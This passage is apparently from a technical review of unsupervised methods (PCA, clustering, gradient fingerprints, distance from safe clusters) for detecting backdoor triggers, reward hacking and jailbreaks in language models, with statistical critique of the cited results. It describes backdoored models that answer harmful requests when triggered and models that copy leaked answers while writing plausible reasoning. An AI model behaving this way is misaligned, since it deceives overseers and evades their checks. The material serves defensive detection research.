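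Spectral Signatures, by Tran, Li and Madry (2018), ranks examples instead of clustering them. Within each class, it finds the first principal component of the activations and removes the examples that lie furthest along it in either direction. The defender then retrains the classifier. Tran and colleagues tested this on small photographs, with 5,000 per class and 5% or 10% of one class poisoned. In most tests, the trigger almost entirely stopped working after retraining. To decide how many examples to remove, the defender has to assume an upper limit on the number poisoned.

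Both methods use class labels to analyse each class separately, which makes poisoned examples a larger share of the data being analysed. If they make up 10% of one class out of ten, they are only about 1% of the whole dataset. Separating the classes also removes the differences between them, just as subtracting topic means removes the differences between topics. A set of prompts has no such labels unless the researcher supplies them.

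Later work found that the first component often reflects ordinary variation within the class when there are few poisoned examples. SPECTRE, by Hayase and colleagues (2021), therefore estimates how the clean examples vary and rescales the activations to make this variation equal in all directions before looking for the poisoned group. An attacker can also weaken the separation that all these methods rely on.

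### Ten triggered prompts among 636

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show how much the size of the rare group matters in a language model. They studied a backdoored model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. They took 313 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 write a harmless request with similar syntax for each. For every prompt, they recorded the residual stream after each layer at the point where the reply begins, and joined these into one vector.

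They then computed principal components twice, using all 626 original prompts each time. When they added 313 triggered versions of the harmful requests, the first two components separated the triggered prompts from the rest, but adding only ten wasn't enough. Both plots showed the triggered prompts, so the second one failed because its components didn't point in directions that separate those prompts from the others.

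The size of the group explains much of this. As in the tumour data, a group that makes up a share p of the prompts adds a variance of

p × (1 − p) × gap²

This shrinks almost in proportion to p when p is small. The same formula applies to the difference between harmful and harmless requests, which has its own gap.

| Triggered prompts | Total | Share triggered | Variance from the trigger | Variance from harmfulness |
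|---|---|---|---|---|
| 313 | 939 | 33.3% | 0.222 × trigger gap² | 0.222 × harmfulness gap² |
| 10 | 636 | 1.6% | 0.015 × trigger gap² | 0.250 × harmfulness gap² |

Going from 313 triggered prompts to ten reduces the variance due to the trigger by a factor of about 14, although the trigger's effect on each prompt is the same. With 313, the trigger and harmfulness contribute equally to the variance if their gaps are equal. With ten, the trigger gap has to be about four times the harmfulness gap to contribute as much. If it is smaller, harmfulness contributes more than the trigger, and topic, length and other features may too.

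Noise alone would also make a smaller group of prompts harder to detect. With unit noise in 4,096 dimensions, the first principal component begins to show two groups when the squared distance between their means is about 9 if one group has 313 of 939 prompts, and about 164 if it has ten of 636.

Zhong and Raghunathan judged separation from plots of the first two components and tried only two group sizes, so the experiment doesn't show how many triggered prompts are enough. The trigger might also have appeared in a later component.

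In this model, sorting prompts by whether they were answered or refused might help, much as sorting by class label does in Activation Clustering. If the backdoor works as intended, the answered prompts are the 313 harmless ones and the ten triggered ones. The triggered share rises to 3.1%, and the refused prompts no longer add variation. But the triggered prompts would be the only harmful ones left, so a cluster of them could reflect harmfulness instead of the trigger.

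They also cite AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, in which the F1 score of principal component analysis fell from 0.695 to 0.038 when the share of positive examples dropped from half to 1%. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are positive with the share of positive examples that are flagged. Part of the fall comes from the score itself, since flagging every example would give 0.667 at half and 0.020 at 1%. Principal component analysis was therefore only slightly better than flagging everything in both cases.

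Their own method avoids the rare-group problem by analysing the model's weights. It subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned one and finds the main directions of the difference. It then flags any input whose activations lie unusually far along one of these directions, compared with about 50,000 ordinary conversations. The false positive rate was below 1%. The researchers report a detection rate of 93–100% across nine kinds of backdoored model, but their detailed results show 67% for one kind. The method needs the original model's weights but no examples of the trigger.

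### Clusters of gradients instead of activations

Reward hacking can be hard to see in a model's written reasoning. In one test in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the prompt for a maths problem contained the answer, disguised as a problem number. The model could copy the answer and still write out plausible steps.

The researchers clustered gradients instead of activations. A gradient measures how changing a model's parameters would change the probability the model assigns to a response. For each response, they calculated the gradient for a small set of added parameters in five layers, compressed it with a random projection and scaled it to length 1. They then used k-means to divide the responses into two clusters.

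K-means doesn't identify which cluster contains the hacking. An expert is meant to name each cluster after reading the 16 responses nearest its centre, but the researchers used a strong language model instead. The method thus depends on 32 outside judgements, and a mistake in naming the clusters would reverse every label.

The test sets contained 1,498 maths problems, 2,297 programming problems and 730 logic questions. For maths and programming, the researchers counted a correct response as hacking if the model failed when they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. The logic questions had only a few options, so the model could guess, and GPT-5 instead judged whether the reasoning was sound. F1 was about 80% on programming and logic, compared with about 60% for the better of two existing detectors.

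The meaning of these scores depends on how common hacking was. If F1 is calculated with hacking as the class to detect, labelling every response as hacking would score 67% when half the responses are hacking, and 80% when two-thirds are. The researchers used checkpoints from when hacking was present but not yet dominant.

On the maths problems, F1 fell once hacking exceeded 90% of responses, which made honest responses the rare group. When honest responses are 10% of the total, the difference between the two groups adds 0.09 × gap² to the variance, compared with 0.25 × gap² at an even split. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to k-means, which tends to produce balanced clusters and here would do so by splitting the hacked responses.

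A more practical experiment used the clusters to choose training data. Of the maths responses kept after filtering with the method, 88% passed the test with a wrong leaked answer, compared with 71% of those kept with the better existing detector. Further training on the responses kept with the method gave a true accuracy of 37.1% in maths, compared with 32.0% for a random selection and 48.4% for a model trained without leaked answers.

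On maths, clusters of hidden activations from the same layers and clusters of text embeddings both did worse than clusters of gradients at most stages of training. Even a linear classifier trained on the activations with labels usually did worse. The success with gradients is therefore not evidence that clustering activations would find the same behaviour.

### Distance from clusters of safe examples

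Without examples of the unsafe behaviour, researchers can instead cluster safe examples and flag anything far from every cluster. Chen, Kur and colleagues tried this on six language models, with about 206,000 safe examples for each, in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026).

They recorded the activation vector at the last token of the model's response and converted it to sparse autoencoder features. Their simpler method groups the safe examples with k-means and keeps the features that are most often active. A new example's score is its distance from the nearest cluster centre, measured on those features. The clustered data contains no examples from the rare group, so the method doesn't need that group to influence the clusters.

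The tests covered harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreak attacks. Averaged over the five larger models, the scores reached an AUROC of 0.904, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A version that learns a separate set of features for each cluster reached 0.909. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an example is from the overall mean after allowing for the normal variation in each direction, reached 0.893 without clusters or sparse features. Clustering therefore added little on average. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples did much better, with AUROCs between 0.972 and 0.993 on these models.

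On Llama 3 8B, the simpler method had a high AUROC of 0.937, but it caught only 46% of unsafe examples at a threshold that flagged 5% of safe ones.

The simpler method failed more seriously when Chen and colleagues added two kinds of benign text that were absent from the safe examples. Its AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. The lowest figure is well below chance, so on that model the method tended to rank harmless examples as more suspicious than unsafe ones. Distance from the safe clusters can't distinguish harmless examples with unfamiliar topics or formats from unsafe ones.

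The clusters helped correct this. Unsafe examples and new benign ones tended to fall nearest to different clusters, so the researchers adjusted the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe and 1% of the new benign data. This raised the simpler method's AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986, but using labels means the method is no longer unsupervised.

Chen and colleagues argue that the method is feasible because effective dimension is low within clusters. They define effective dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance, which differs from the definition used here. The sparse autoencoder had 16,384 features.

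| Model | All features | Most active features overall | Most active features in each cluster (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 51 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43 | 41 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78 | 18 | 17.5 |

If 22 components account for 90% of the variance, the effective dimension as defined here can't exceed 22/0.9², or about 27. The safe examples in a typical cluster therefore vary mainly in a few directions.

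It is less clear that low dimension within clusters explains the detection results. Choosing the most active features separately for each cluster gave the lowest dimensions in the table, but using these features in the simpler method reduced its average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790.

A researcher also could not use the 40 prompts to check for low dimension, because the number of components needed to reach 90% would depend mostly on the number of prompts. A low count is informative in the safety study because thousands of examples could have produced a much higher one.

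### Tighter subgroups, weaker detection

Clear clusters can also make detection worse. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) represented prompts with a separate sentence encoder, so their vectors aren't activations of the model under attack. They used safety labels to train the encoder to place harmful prompts near one another and away from benign ones. They then ran k-means separately on the harmful and benign prompts and used the cluster centres as prototypes. A new prompt gets the label of the nearest prototype.

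On the WildGuardMix benchmark, the prototypes were built from 7,919 prompts and tested on 8,154, of which 47% were benign. Accuracy was 94.1%, almost the same as the 94.4% of a classifier that used the same encoder and 36,000 more labelled prompts. This is a much easier problem than finding a rare group without labels, because the groups were balanced and every prompt was labelled.

The researchers then tried to make the subgroups of harmful prompts more distinct. They divided the prompts into clusters with k-means, then used further training to pull the members of each cluster together and push different clusters apart. They repeated this five times on two benchmarks. The second, BeaverTails, contains questions with answers.

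| Benchmark and stage | Silhouette among harmful subgroups | Silhouette, harmful against benign | AUROC of prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, before | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.986 |
| WildGuardMix, after | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.961 |
| BeaverTails, before | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.877 |
| BeaverTails, after | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.833 |

The harmful subgroups became much more distinct from one another, but harmful prompts became less distinct from benign ones, and detection got worse. Training rewarded the encoder for tightening its own k-means clusters, so the high silhouette scores among subgroups aren't independent evidence that the subgroups are real. Qiu and Li recommend judging the refinement by detection performance.

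The classifier's performance fell less than the prototypes' did, with its AUROC on WildGuardMix dropping from 0.987 to 0.979. Like the probes discussed earlier, it can use the direction that separates harmful from benign prompts even when other differences grow larger.

The pattern didn't hold on a third benchmark, with 896 test conversations. There, prototypes initially flagged every conversation when given the user's accumulated messages. Accuracy rose from 63% to 89% over five rounds of refinement, but the decision threshold also changed between rounds, so the improvement may not have come from tighter subgroups.

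Prototypes also transferred poorly to other data. Average accuracy was 72% across 12 tests in which the encoder and prototypes came from one benchmark and the test prompts from another. Differences in the benchmarks' formats and definitions of harm could both contribute.

### One answer at a time or a whole batch

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, compared judging each answer as it arrives with collecting many suspicious answers before deciding which ones are unusual. Its researchers trained Mistral 7B to answer questions accurately when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as "Alice", and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained a name from another set, such as "Bob".

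The detectors received a trusted set of easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to flag Bob-like behaviour on hard questions with names absent from that set. In an earlier version with only the names "Alice" and "Bob", a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Adding more names made the task harder on some datasets.

For answers judged one at a time, Mahalanobis distance from the trusted activations worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.87. For batches, a method based on SPECTRE worked best, with an average of 0.94. This method rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in all directions, then looks for directions in which the batch varies more. The rescaling removes much of the ordinary variation that could hide a group of unusual answers, and using a batch makes many unusual answers of the same kind easier to detect because their effects add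 up.

The averages cover ten datasets with very different results. On seven, Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988 and the batch method about 1. The averages therefore imply that on the other three, Mahalanobis distance averaged a little under 0.6 and the batch method about 0.79. One of these three asked about scientific facts, and the correct label was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones. A detector comparing the two sets could easily pick up that difference instead of Bob's behaviour.

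The plots also show other variation unrelated to the unusual behaviour. For questions about the population of cities, activations at layer 1 formed strong clusters that matched none of the known categories (true or false, easy or hard, Alice or Bob). At layer 16, the first component separated Alice-like from Bob-like behaviour. The second largely separated the trusted questions from normal hard ones, perhaps because the hard questions were about smaller cities. For questions about sentiment, layer 16 separated true from false answers but not Alice from Bob. A researcher without labels would have seen structure in all these plots but could not have told which structure reflected the unusual behaviour.

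### Group size, gap and nuisance variation

| Study | Data | Smaller or unusual group | Outside information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Raghunathan | 939 or 636 prompts | 33% or 1.6% triggered | None for the components | Separated at 33%, not at 1.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 730 to 2,297 responses per task | Varied during training | Names for two clusters, from 16 responses each | F1 of about 80% on two tasks |
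| Chen and colleagues | About 206,000 safe examples per model | No unsafe examples in the clusters | Knowledge that the examples were safe | AUROC of 0.90–0.91 on five larger models |
| Qiu and Li | 7,919 prompts for prototypes | 47% benign in the test data | A safety label for every prompt | AUROC of 0.986 before refinement |
| EleutherAI | Ten question datasets | Bob-like answers among normal ones | A trusted set of normal answers | AUROC of 0.87 singly, 0.94 in batches |

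The gap depends partly on how the behaviour got into the model. Zhong and Raghunathan studied a planted backdoor. EleutherAI trained its models to behave in two distinct ways and excluded two datasets on which training failed to produce a satisfactory difference. A behaviour that nobody trained on purpose may have a smaller gap, so the near-perfect scores on seven datasets may overstate how well clustering would work on an ordinary model.

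None of these studies used a small set of prompts. The closest was the backdoor comparison with ten triggered prompts, but its whole set was still 16 times the size of the running example. The reward-hacking study used 16 responses per cluster only to name clusters that k-means had already found in hundreds or thousands of responses.

A set of 40 prompts can't contain a meaningful group of very rare prompts unless the researcher selects for them. If 1% of ordinary prompts contained a trigger, a random set of 40 would have a 67% chance of containing none, and a researcher would need to sample about 2,000 prompts to collect 20 with the trigger. Researchers can select prompts that the model refuses because refusals are visible in its responses, but they can't select prompts with a hidden trigger unless they already know the trigger.
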